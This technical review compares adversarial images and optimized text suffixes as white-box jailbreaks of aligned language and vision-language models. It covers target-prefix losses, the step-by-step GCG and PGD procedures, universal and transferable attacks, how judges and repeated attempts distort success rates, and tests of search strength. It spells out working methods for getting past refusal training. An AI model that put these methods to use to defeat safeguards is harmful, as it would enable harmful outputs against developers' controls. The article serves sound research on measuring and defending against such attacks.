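# Adversarial images and optimized text suffixes as white-box jailbreaks of aligned language models

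## What is being compared, and what a fair comparison requires

Adversarial images and adversarial suffixes are inputs that an attacker optimizes to make a language model answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. For an image, the attacker optimizes the pixels. For a suffix, the attacker optimizes a string of tokens (the words and word fragments in which a language model reads text) and adds it to the request. Both searches use the model's weights. Since 2023, researchers have tried both attacks on vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in text. Images did much better in the early results, but it is harder to say how much of that advantage comes from images themselves and how much from weak text searches and loosely matched experiments.

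### Aligned models, jailbreaks and access to the weights

After pretraining on internet text, a language model can continue a passage, but it follows instructions badly and readily reproduces the toxicity of its sources. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) describes the two techniques that developers mainly use to correct this. Instruction tuning trains the model on pairs of instructions and good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a second model to imitate human preferences between answers, then tunes the language model towards answers that the second model rates highly. In jailbreak research, an aligned model is a language model that has learned, through training like this, to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The term does not imply that the model shares human values in any deeper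 sense.

A jailbreak is an input that gets past an aligned model's refusals. People wrote the earliest ones by hand, using role-play and other persuasion tricks. An optimized suffix or image need not mean anything to a human reader and may look like noise.

How an attacker can build an adversarial input depends on their access to the model. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes white-box access, where the attacker has the full model, from black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs and read responses. A black-box attacker has to build a stand-in model and hope that attacks that work on it also work on the target. An attacker may also have partial access, for instance to the weights from before fine-tuning. This is realistic for vision-language models because many of them start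 from a public language model.

White-box access gives the attacker gradients. The attacker picks a loss, a number that falls as the model gets closer to the wanted behaviour, and uses backpropagation to compute how a slight change in each number from input to output would affect it. Most of the attacks use a loss based on a target prefix, the opening words of a compliant answer. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) chose such a target partly because one pass through the model is enough to score it, and partly because they found that a model that begins with harmful output tends to continue without further help.

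Carlini and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of attacker. A malicious user has no reason to disguise an adversarial input, but a third party who plants one in material that an honest user's assistant will process may need it to look innocent. Most comparisons of images with suffixes assume a malicious user and therefore don't limit how much the search can distort the image.

### How an image reaches the language model

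A language model computes with vectors. It looks up each text token in a table to get the token's embedding, the vector that enters the model at that position.

An adapter model lets an existing language model take pictures as input. A pretrained vision encoder such as CLIP turns the pixels into image features, and a projection (in some models a single linear layer) turns the features into vectors the same size as text embeddings. These vectors take up positions in the input next to the embedded words of the request. In MiniGPT-4, a 2023 adapter model built on the language model Vicuna, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels fills 32 positions. The existing language model, which produces all the text, is called the language backbone.

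In an image attack, the encoder, projection and backbone are all differentiable, so the chain rule gives the gradient of the target prefix's probability with respect to each pixel. Projected gradient descent (PGD) can then improve the image in many small steps. A text attacker can also compute a gradient with respect to a token's embedding, but a small step along it lands on a vector that matches no token, and the attacker can only enter tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Text searches such as greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) therefore have to use the gradient as a rough guide to which tokens to try, and test the candidates one by one.

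Fusion models put images in much the same position as text. Such a model learns from text and images together from the start and turns both into discrete tokens. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, attacked Meta's Chameleon, at the time the only open family of this type. Its image tokenizer encodes a picture into 1,024 vectors, z₁ to z₁₀₂₄, and replaces each with an entry from a fixed codebook c₁, c₂, and so on:

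k(j) = the index k that minimizes the distance ‖zⱼ − cₖ‖

The backbone receives only the tokens k(1) to k(1024). A slight change to a pixel moves zⱼ slightly, but the closest codebook entry nearly always stays the same, so the token does not change. At a boundary between two entries, the token changes abruptly. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the boundaries, so it gives plain gradient descent no direction in which to change the pixels. Rando and colleagues worked around this by training a small network to approximate the codebook step with a smooth function. Unlike attacks on adapter models, their attack on a fusion model therefore depends on how good that approximation is.

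### What a success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of test requests for which a judge counts the response as a successful jailbreak. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it in a form that exposes its moving parts:

ASR = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for some attempt t ≤ K]

Here n is the number of requests, yᵢₜ is the model's response to request qᵢ on attempt t, and J is the judge, which returns 1 for a success. The bracket counts a request once if any of up to K attempts succeeds. Changing J or K changes the rate even if the attack stays the same.

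The crudest judges match strings. Carlini and colleagues counted a response as toxic if it contained a chosen offensive word, but they found a few responses in which the model used the word and then retracted or disowned it. A word list also misses harmful advice in polite prose. Another common check counts an attack as successful if the response contains no refusal phrase, or if it opens compliantly. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, writes that this check takes little compute and is reproducible but is a weak proxy for compliance. It suits optimized attacks particularly badly, because their search optimizes for a compliant opening.

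Nguyen and colleagues put responses to the same attacks through three judges: a refusal-phrase check, a trained classifier, and a language model that scores how specific and convincing the answer is. For GCG on 50 requests they report:

| Model under attack | No refusal phrase | Classifier | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 34% | 4% | 18% |
| Vicuna-7B | 90% | 36% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74% | 24% | 28% |

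On Vicuna, the attack succeeds nearly always or about a third of the time, depending on which judge scores it. Neither the classifier nor the language-model judge consistently gives the higher success rate. Nguyen and colleagues ran the experiment once, claim no statistical significance, and did not validate their language-model judge in this setting, so the table shows how far judges can diverge but not which is right.

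Mu compared six automated judges with human labels. Among the better judges, the HarmBench classifier agreed with the human verdict on 88.3% of 400 responses that included refusals, StrongReject on 89.5%, and JADES, which splits a request into sub-questions and scores each, on 92.3%. On 330 harder responses, none of them outright refusals, the JailbreakBench judge had a precision of 64.7%, which means that human labellers had rejected more than a third of the successes it reported. Rando and colleagues scored their Chameleon attacks with JailbreakBench's judges, but Mu's figure cannot be used to correct their results, because Mu ran the judge's instructions on a different underlying model and on responses to different attacks.

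Human labels are the usual reference, but human readers also disagree. Qi and colleagues sorted sampled outputs by hand in their illustrative tests. Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, labelled 1,800 responses themselves. Their agreement on 100 of these was 0.674 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

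It is tempting to think that a mediocre judge does no harm as long as both attacks face the same one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show why this fails. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Both can differ with the kind of response. In their example two systems each have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates come out at 60% and 46%. They suggest that suffixes of nonsense characters may push a model into rambling, invented answers that judges mistake for compliance. That would flatter the text side of a comparison with images. An image could derail a model in the same way, and only judge errors reported separately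 for images and suffixes would settle which side gains.

The number of attempts K matters as much as the judge. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues attribute one published ranking to this effect. The ranking compared GCG's 31% success rate, from a single response per request, with a rival method's 89%, from the best of 392. They also sent a set of unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with highly random sampling, and at least one response passed the judge for 83% of the requests. They considered many requests in the source benchmark not really harmful, so the 83% overstates the danger, but repeated attempts still raise the measured success rate.

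### Universality and transfer

If an attack needs a new search for every request, the computation required grows with the number of requests. A universal attack is one image or suffix that works for many requests, including requests not used to make it. An attack transfers if it succeeds against a model other than the one it was optimized on, which would let someone use an open model to attack a closed one.

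Chouldechova and colleagues use notation that distinguishes transfer from universality. Suppose the attacker builds the input with a model L₀ and a set of requests D₀, and the experimenter tests it on a model L with requests D. Transfer concerns whether the input works when L differs from L₀, and universality concerns whether it works on requests in D that were not in D₀. An image can be universal on one model without transferring to any other.

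Papers do not always distinguish universality from transfer. Qi and colleagues call an image universal when it works across instructions and transferable when it works across models. Rando and colleagues use "transfer attack" for a single image optimized on up to 20 requests and tested on 80 unseen ones, on the same Chameleon model, but they also describe images as failing to transfer across models. "Direct attack" has two meanings as well. For Rando and colleagues it is an attack tested on the same request it was optimized on, while for Chouldechova and colleagues it is an attack on the model used to build it. A claim about transferability is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what changed between optimization and testing.

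### Conditions for a fair comparison

If an image beats a suffix, the result says something about images only if not much else differed. Five conditions cover most of what can go wrong:

- Both attacks face the same backbone weights, and so the same learned refusals.
- Both searches optimize the same objective, whether a target prefix or a body of harmful text.
- The test requests, the judge and the number of responses per request are the same.
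- The optimized image and the optimized text fill a comparable number of input positions.
- Both searches use comparable compute.

In practice the last two conflict. Qi and colleagues gave image and text 32 positions each in MiniGPT-4 and optimized both on the same 66 sentences for 5,000 iterations. The text search still took roughly 12 times the compute, because each of its steps has to try many candidate tokens. If the image attack does better in this setup, extra compute cannot be the reason. Rando and colleagues gave their image attack 1,024 positions and the suffix 20, and by their count the image attack still needed only about a third of the compute per success. Their design equalizes neither positions nor compute, but it shows how much compute each method needs in roughly the form people use.

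Even when an image and a text suffix fill the same number of positions, the image has far more possible values. Qi and colleagues calculate that an image filling 32 positions can take about 10^362,507 different combinations of pixel values, while 32 words from a dictionary of 10,000 allow 10^128 combinations. It seems better to treat this difference as part of what is being compared than as an unfair advantage for the image, since the larger and smoother space is the main reason anyone expected images to be the easier attack.

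### When the same backbone is not the same model

The condition on weights is easy to get wrong because a model "built on Vicuna" may or may not keep Vicuna's weights. Carlini and colleagues note that MiniGPT-4 keeps Vicuna frozen and trains only parts of the connection between encoder and backbone. LLaVA, another adapter model from 2023, fine-tunes Vicuna along with the projection. Its backbone therefore has Vicuna's architecture and most of its knowledge, but its weights are different and it may not refuse the same requests.

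Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, tested this by sending identical text, with no image, to vision-language models and to the language models they came from. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered none of about 500 harmful requests. MiniGPT-v2, a later relative of MiniGPT-4 that does retrain its backbone, answered 19%. They judged responses by checking for refusal phrases, so the absolute numbers may be inaccurate. MiniGPT-v2 also accepted more harmless requests that merely sound dangerous (88.8% against 68.4%), which suggests it had become more compliant in general. Pantazopoulos and colleagues, using human labels, found that all three of their vision-language models gave harmful responses more often than their backbones did. They always supplied an image, even if only a blank one, so their result doesn't separate the effect of retraining from the effect of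 including an image.

It is less clear which part of the retraining weakens safety. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) links fine-tuning a larger share of the parameters to a greater loss of safety. Zong and colleagues found the reverse in LLaVA, where versions trained with LoRA, a method that adjusts far fewer parameters, refused less often than fully fine-tuned ones. The difference mostly disappeared when they removed harmful examples from the training data, which suggests that the data matters as much as the number of parameters adjusted. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) points instead to changes in particular "safety layers". Freezing these layers during training preserved some of the refusals, while freezing other layers did not seem to help.

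A fair comparison of the attacks therefore has to run the suffix search on the vision-language model itself. Zong and colleagues appended a fixed, unoptimized instruction telling the model to begin its answer with a compliant phrase. It succeeded on 49.8% of requests to Vicuna-13B and on 74.2% of the same requests to the LLaVA model made from it. Anyone who compared an image attack on LLaVA with a suffix attack on Vicuna could attribute a gap of that size to the image when it came from the difference between the models.

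## How the search over pixels and the search over tokens work

Image attacks and suffix attacks mostly minimize the same loss, but an image attacker can adjust pixels slightly, while a suffix attacker has to swap whole tokens. This difference in the search explains most of the gap in compute and probably some of the gap in success.

### The shared objective

Let q be the request, a the adversarial input (an image or a suffix), and t₁ to t_H the tokens of the target prefix t. The attacker looks for the a that minimizes

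L(a) = −log p(t | q, a) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | q, a, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

A language model produces one token at a time, so the probability of the whole H-token prefix is a product of H probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) write the loss for a suffix in this form in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the paper that introduced GCG. Carlini and colleagues minimize the same quantity over pixels.

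To compute L, the attacker places the target tokens after the request as if the model had already written them, and reads off the probability the model gives to each. This is called teacher forcing, and it needs only one forward pass (one run of the model from input to output). Scoring an answer that the model wrote itself would take a forward pass for every token, and the attacker would have to backpropagate through all of them.

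Suppose the target prefix has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The prefix then has a probability of 0.432 and the loss is 0.84. Each token has a probability above one half, so a model that always picks the most likely next token will write exactly this prefix. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* that a total probability of at least one half (a loss of about 0.69 or less) guarantees that such a model will write the target. They found that much lower probabilities often suffice in practice.

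### Why attackers optimize only the opening

Zou and colleagues give two reasons not to use a complete harmful answer as the target t. A request has many acceptable answers, and the model may be very unlikely to produce the attacker's chosen wording. A full answer also fits only one request, so it doesn't help an attacker who wants one suffix that works for many requests.

They therefore use a short phrase in which the model agrees to help and restates the request. The restatement matters more for text than for images. Carlini and colleagues often needed only the first token of the target when they optimized an image. A text suffix, however, can make an agreeable first word likely by changing the subject, in which case the model goes on to do something harmless.

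The opening of an answer has so much influence on the rest because safety training changes the model's predictions most there. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fed the same harmful answers to aligned models and their base models, and measured how far the two models' predictions diverged at each token. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on.

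They also supplied the opening of the answer themselves. The Llama 2 7B base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When they started its answer with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. When they gave aligned models the first tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

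Their explanation is that ordinary training gives a model little practice at recovering once it has begun a harmful response. People who write example refusals do not begin them with harmful text. Reinforcement learning scores the model on its own outputs, so once those reliably open with a refusal, training rarely penalizes what would follow a compliant opening. If an attacker can make the first few tokens compliant, the model then behaves much like the base model.

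A low loss still doesn't guarantee a useful answer. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) hand-labelled 800 responses to GCG attacks on Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and counted a success only if the answer was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic. By that standard, roughly 90% of the attacks failed on every model. As the loss fell, outright refusals became rarer, but incomplete and unfaithful answers replaced them, and the failure rate stayed above 80%. Gemma 2 rarely refused directly, but it usually wrote the target prefix and then failed to provide the answer the prefix introduced.

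To test whether a weak search was to blame, Zhu and colleagues wrote the prefix into the model's answer themselves, as if a perfect search had reached a loss of zero. Refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) similarly reports that models often repeat a generic affirmative prefix and then refuse.

Developers can also train against this weakness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with standard preference training on three models. Its measure of how strongly a model suppresses unsafe text, averaged over positions 20 to 100 of the response, rose from 3.3 to 9.0, and the models resisted better when an attacker supplied the opening. Making such a model produce a target prefix, with an image or a suffix, helps an attacker less.

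Both attacks share the objective, so its weakness should lower the success of both, but it can still distort a comparison between them. If PGD reaches a low loss more often than a token search does, a judge that scores only the opening of each answer will show a large lead for images, even if the rest of the answer is usually useless to the attacker.

### Small steps on pixels

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for PGD as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. Mądry and colleagues used it to raise the loss of an image classifier. A jailbreak attacker wants the loss to fall, so one sign changes:

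xₛ₊₁ = Π( xₛ − α · sign(∇L(xₛ)) )

Here xₛ is the image after s steps, ∇L(xₛ) is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each pixel value, α is the step size, and Π is a geometric projection, unrelated to the projection layer of an adapter model.

At each step, the attacker runs a forward pass on the image, the request and the target prefix to compute L, then a backward pass to get the derivative of L with respect to each pixel value. The attacker lowers a value by α if its derivative is positive and raises it by α if the derivative is negative. Because only the sign matters, a value with a tiny derivative changes as much as one with a large derivative.

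Finally, the projection Π moves any value that has left the allowed range back to the nearest allowed one. Suppose the attacker wants to stay within 16 brightness levels of an original photograph, and a pixel that started at 100 has reached 118. The projection sets it to 116. An attacker who doesn't care what the picture looks like only has to keep each value between 0 and 255. Qi and colleagues, in the 2023 image attack, tried both, starting from a photograph of a panda with a limit and from random noise without one. Carlini and colleagues started from random pixels, set a limit too loose to restrict the search, and ran at most 500 steps.

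The steps are small because the gradient describes the slope only at the current image. An older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single large step in the same direction and so relies on a slope that may no longer hold where the step ends. Small steps can still add up to a lot. To a first approximation, one step lowers the loss by

α · Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values to sum over. Each change may be too slight to see, but nearly all of them push the loss the same way.

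Gradient descent can get stuck at a point where every small change makes the result worse. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting PGD 100,000 times from random points around each of five images. The runs ended at widely separated images, but their final losses were close together with no extreme outliers, so the starting point hardly mattered. This evidence comes from classifiers of handwritten digits and tiny photographs, and it applies only indirectly to a language model with a vision encoder. Still, it may explain why image attackers seldom worry about which image they start from. Fusion models require an extra step, since the attacker first needs a differentiable substitute for the image tokenizer.

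### Estimating the effect of a token swap

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Llama 2's, a 20-token suffix allows about 640,000 single-token replacements. Running the model on all of them at every step would take too long, so most text attacks first estimate which replacements are promising.

Picking a row from the embedding table has no derivative, so the estimate relies on writing the lookup differently. *ADAPT* (2026) explains the usual method. The attacker represents the token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table returns the same row as the lookup, and multiplication has a derivative. A backward pass therefore gives one number for every token in the vocabulary at every position of the suffix.

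If Eₐ is the embedding of the current token, E_b that of a possible replacement, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position, the estimated change in loss is

ΔL ≈ (E_b − Eₐ) · g

This is the same linear approximation that PGD uses, except that the attacker cannot choose the step size because training has already fixed the embedding E_b.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) used this estimate in *HotFlip* to find character changes that mislead text classifiers, and noted that one backward pass saves many forward passes. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) searches for prompts that draw out a model's knowledge. It picks one position, shortlists the tokens with the best estimates there, and then runs the model on each. Jones and colleagues' ARCA also works through positions one at a time, but it averages gradients taken at several random tokens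 and calculates part of the objective exactly before it tests a shortlist. GBDA, from *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021), optimizes a probability distribution over the vocabulary at each position instead of swapping tokens. It feeds the model blended embeddings during optimization and samples strings from the distributions at the end.

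GBDA comes closest to treating text like an image, which causes a problem when it converts the result back to real tokens. A blend of embeddings can have a low loss even if the strings sampled from it do not, so Guo and colleagues sample repeatedly until a string works or they reach a limit.

All four methods predate GCG, and the first comparisons of image and text attacks used these earlier methods for the text attacks. Carlini and colleagues used ARCA and GBDA, and Qi and colleagues used AutoPrompt's search in 2023.

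### One step of GCG

GCG takes AutoPrompt's recipe and applies it to all positions of the suffix at once. One step runs as follows:

1. The attacker runs the model on the request, the current suffix and the target prefix, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at each suffix position.
2. For each position, the attacker shortlists the k tokens with the most favourable estimates.
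3. The attacker makes B copies of the suffix and changes one token in each, choosing the position at random and the new token at random from that position's shortlist.
4. The attacker runs the model on every copy and computes its exact loss.
5. The copy with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix.

In their main experiments, Zou and colleagues used 20-token suffixes, with k = 256 and B = 512, and ran the search for 500 steps. The shortlists hold 5,120 possible swaps, and each step tests about a tenth of them, or less than 0.1% of all possible single-token swaps. In the algorithm as they wrote it, the best copy replaces the current suffix even if its loss is higher, so the loss can go up from one step to the next.

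GCG is greedy because it takes the best tested swap without looking further ahead, and it is a coordinate method because it changes a single position per step. AutoPrompt chooses that position before it tests candidates, while GCG compares candidates across different positions. Zou and colleagues found that, for the same number of forward passes, GCG made Vicuna-7B reproduce 88% of a set of harmful strings exactly, against 25% for AutoPrompt.

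### Why the gradient cannot choose the token by itself

A simple example shows what goes wrong when the attacker trusts the estimate. Suppose the embedding is a single number x, the loss is (x − 1)², and the current token is at x = 0. The loss is 1 and the gradient is −2, so a small increase in x lowers the loss. An image attacker can move x to 0.1, but a text attacker can only switch to a token at 0.8 or one at 3.

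| Change | New x | Loss predicted from the gradient | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small step, as for a pixel | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| Token at 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.04 |
| Token at 3 | 3 | −5 | 4 |

Ranking by gradient puts the token at 3 first, although choosing it would quadruple the loss and choosing the token at 0.8 would reduce it almost to zero. The gradient predicts a negative loss for both tokens, which is impossible here. The prediction is off by exactly x², which is 0.01 for the small step, 0.64 for the token at 0.8 and 9 for the token at 3. The estimate is good for short moves but bad for long ones, and token swaps are usually long moves.

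GCG would run the model on both tokens, find losses of 0.04 and 4, and keep the token at 0.8. This works only if that token is on the shortlist. If the shortlist had room for only one token, the attacker would have tested only the token at 3. ARCA averages slopes to improve the ranking itself. The slopes at the two replacement tokens are −0.4 and 4, and their average of 1.8 correctly ranks 0.8 above 3, but wrongly ranks staying at 0 above both. Jones and colleagues conjecture that averaging helps because first-order estimates "degrade with distance", and in their experiments it did better than a single gradient at the current token.

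Ten signed steps of 0.1 bring the image attacker's x to 1 and the loss to zero. The text attacker is left with a loss of 0.04, because no other token is closer to 1. In a real model, the embeddings have thousands of dimensions and the suffix has many positions, so a later swap at another position can compensate for a poor fit at this one, but the attacker still has to find that swap.

*Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) also finds, for actual language models, that the gradient does not accurately estimate the loss after a swap, so each new suffix has to be checked. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the computed gradient in GCG with a predicted one and keeps the rest of the algorithm unchanged. The prediction need not be exact, because the final choice still depends on the true loss.

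### The cost of one step

One PGD step on an image takes one forward pass and one backward pass. The backward pass computes the gradient for every pixel at once, so the attacker doesn't have to test each pixel separately.

Each GCG step takes a forward and a backward pass, then another forward pass to test each candidate. With 512 candidates, these tests account for nearly all the work. Zou and colleagues call them "by far the dominant computation", and the probe-sampling paper aims to speed them up for this reason. Testing fewer candidates reduces the work per step but increases the risk of missing a good swap, so the attacker may need more steps.

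Running time is not proportional to the number of passes, because the candidate suffixes are independent and a large enough graphics processor can run many of them together. An image attacker has to finish each step before starting the next, and each step also runs the vision encoder. The total computation for either search is the computation per step multiplied by the number of steps it needs to succeed, which varies with the model and the request.

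### One input for many requests

To make a universal attack, the attacker adds up the losses for m requests q₁ to q_m, each with its own target prefix t⁽ʲ⁾, and looks for one input that makes the total small:

L_total(a) = −Σⱼ log p(t⁽ʲ⁾ | qⱼ, a)

For an image, this changes little. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the attacker adds the pixel gradients from all the requests and takes the same kind of step as before. If m is large, each step can use a small random batch of requests.

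GCG has to sum over the requests twice, first adding their one-hot gradients to make the shortlists and then adding their exact losses to pick the best candidate. Zou and colleagues scale down large gradients before adding them, so that no single request dominates the shortlists. Every candidate needs a forward pass for every request, so with all 25 requests in their universal experiments, 512 candidates require 12,800 forward passes per step. An image attack using the full set would need 25 forward and 25 backward passes. Zou and colleagues reduce GCG's computation by starting with one request and adding the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones. They say this also gives better results than optimizing for all the requests from the beginning.

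Qi and colleagues' 2023 attack sums over something else. Their loss contains no requests at all:

L_corpus(a) = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | a)

The yⱼ are their 66 harmful sentences, and the attacker adds a request only after the optimization. The idea comes from prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a frozen model to a task by optimizing its input instead of its weights. The sentences serve as a few examples of how a jailbroken model writes, and the attacker hopes the model will generalize from them to requests it has never seen with this input.

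The total loss can fall without more requests succeeding. Suppose two requests have losses of 0.1 and 3.0. The first request's target prefix has a probability of about 90%, so the model almost certainly begins its reply with it. A change that brings both losses to 1.4 lowers the total from 3.1 to 2.8, which counts as progress in either search, but each prefix now has a probability of only about 25%. An image attacker can often recover from such a change with further small adjustments. A suffix attacker needs a token that helps one request without harming the other, which may be hard to find when the same 20 positions must work for every request.

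The same sum can run over several models, which is how Zou and colleagues built suffixes meant to transfer. The models must share a vocabulary, because otherwise the entries of their one-hot gradients refer to different tokens and the attacker cannot add them. Image attackers don't have this problem, because every model that accepts the image receives the same pixels, apart from differences in resizing and scaling.

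## Tests in which a working text input was known to exist

The claim that image attacks succeed where text attacks fail comes from a paper that Carlini and colleagues posted on 26 June 2023. GCG did not exist yet, so for text they used ARCA, which swaps tokens one position at a time, and GBDA, which optimizes a probability distribution over tokens. Both did badly against Vicuna, while image attacks on vision-language models succeeded every time. Carlini and colleagues suspected that the text searches were too weak to show whether Vicuna was robust, so they tested the searches on cases where a working text input was known to exist.

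### Forcing a toxic word with text

In the first experiment, the attacker tried to make a model produce a particular toxic phrase, one to three tokens long, in the middle of a harmless conversation. Carlini and colleagues took the conversations from Open Assistant, a public dataset of exchanges between a person and an assistant, and the phrases from Jones and colleagues' paper introducing ARCA. The attacker could add up to 30 tokens. The model always output its most likely next token, and a response counted as toxic if the target phrase appeared anywhere in it.

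The attacker controlled only the user's message. A chat application adds a marker after the message to show that the model's turn has begun, so some fixed text always stands between the adversarial tokens and the answer. The attacker needs a string X for which

Gen(P_pre ‖ X ‖ P_post)

contains the toxic word. Gen is the model's response, ‖ joins pieces of text, and P_pre and P_post are the parts of the input that the attacker cannot change. ARCA's designers had assumed an attacker who controls everything right up to the answer, which leaves P_post empty. Even then, ARCA had made GPT-2 produce toxic text less than 40% of the time.

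Carlini and colleagues attacked three models. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, had no chat or safety training. LLaMA, the Meta model from which Vicuna's developers started, had no safety training either. They tried the adversarial tokens both before and after the user's question:

| Model | ARCA, tokens before the question | ARCA, tokens after the question | GBDA, tokens after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
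| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 1% |

They describe both attacks as largely ineffective, which fits the Vicuna row but hardly ARCA's 84% and 61%. When the tokens come after the question, the drop from LLaMA to Vicuna looks like good evidence that alignment training works.

The results for tokens placed before the question weaken that interpretation, because they show that a low success rate can come from a hard search problem as well as from learned refusals. With tokens in that position, ARCA succeeded on only 2% of cases for LLaMA, which had no safety training. Moving the tokens closer to the answer raised the rate to 61% on the same weights. GBDA's 16% success rate on GPT-2, which also had no defences, suggests the same thing.

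The word check can't explain the poor results on Vicuna, because its known errors, such as counting a swear word that the model immediately takes back, inflate the success rate. The true rate is probably a little below 8%. The choice of task is a more serious limitation, because a model might easily produce a rude word in a harmless conversation and still refuse the requests it normally refuses.

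### Robust model or weak attack

When a search fails, either no working input exists or the search has missed one. Let r be the share of cases in which at least one working input exists, and s the share of those cases that the search solves. The observed success rate is

r · s

ARCA's 8% success rate on Vicuna is consistent with both a perfect search (s = 1) when working inputs exist in only 8% of cases and a very weak search (s = 0.08) when they exist in every case. To measure s separately, an experimenter needs cases in which a working input is known to exist (r = 1).

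Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) had built such cases for image classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. Carlini and Tramèr worked on both papers. The experimenter keeps every layer of a supposedly robust classifier except the last, and trains a new last layer for each test image. The new layer puts the image and slightly altered copies of it in one class, and copies altered as much as the rules allow in another. Each copy in the second class is then a working adversarial image. If the attack that the classifier's developers used to demonstrate robustness can't find any, it was too weak to support their claim. The experimenter also tries random guessing, because a test that random guessing can pass is a poor measure of an attack.

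Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, and in 11 cases the original attack failed the test. They compare such a failure to an error in a proof, which leaves open whether the theorem is true. All 11 defences turned out to be vulnerable. Later attacks had already broken nine, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a similar later case, in which the original attack on another image defence passed only 60% of these tests. The defence used randomness that made the loss very uneven, and an attack that averaged over the randomness broke it. A failed test is therefore a good reason to suspect a vulnerability, at least in image classifiers, but it doesn't prove one.

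### Building solvable cases for a language model

For text, Carlini and colleagues used brute force. They placed a sequence of N tokens in front of a short passage from Wikipedia and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. They repeated this for every possible sequence of N tokens, or for a million random ones if there were too many.

Some passages almost completely determine the next token. GPT-2 nearly always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but it may close a square bracket instead if the preceding text opened one just before the name. Carlini and colleagues selected passages like this, where the next token rarely changed, and used the least likely next token they had seen as the target. The attack then had to find N tokens that produced the target, though not necessarily the same ones as the brute-force search.

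They set the target's probability at one in a million and let the attacker control 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens. They averaged the results over eight sets of cases of varying difficulty. They also gave the attacks more tokens than the brute-force search had used, to see whether extra room would help:

| Tokens allowed | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Same number as brute force | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 times as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
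| 5 times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

ARCA missed nearly nine in ten cases that had a solution, and still missed about seven in ten when it had ten times the tokens. Carlini and colleagues list brute force at 100% because they included only cases that brute force had already solved. Brute force is still not a practical attack, since a blind search for a one-in-a-million result needs about a million tries on average.

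They also say that the results are not a criticism of ARCA and GBDA as such, since both largely succeed at the tasks they were designed for. In these tests, a fixed passage separated the adversarial tokens from the output they had to control. Chat attacks have the same difficulty.

### From GPT-2 to Vicuna

The 11.1% estimate of s does not give a reliable value of r for Vicuna. Dividing ARCA's 8% by 11.1% suggests that a working text input existed in about 72% of the Vicuna cases, but the same calculation for LLaMA divides 61% by 11.1% and gives about 550%, which is impossible. ARCA must have been much better at forcing toxic words than at solving the test cases.

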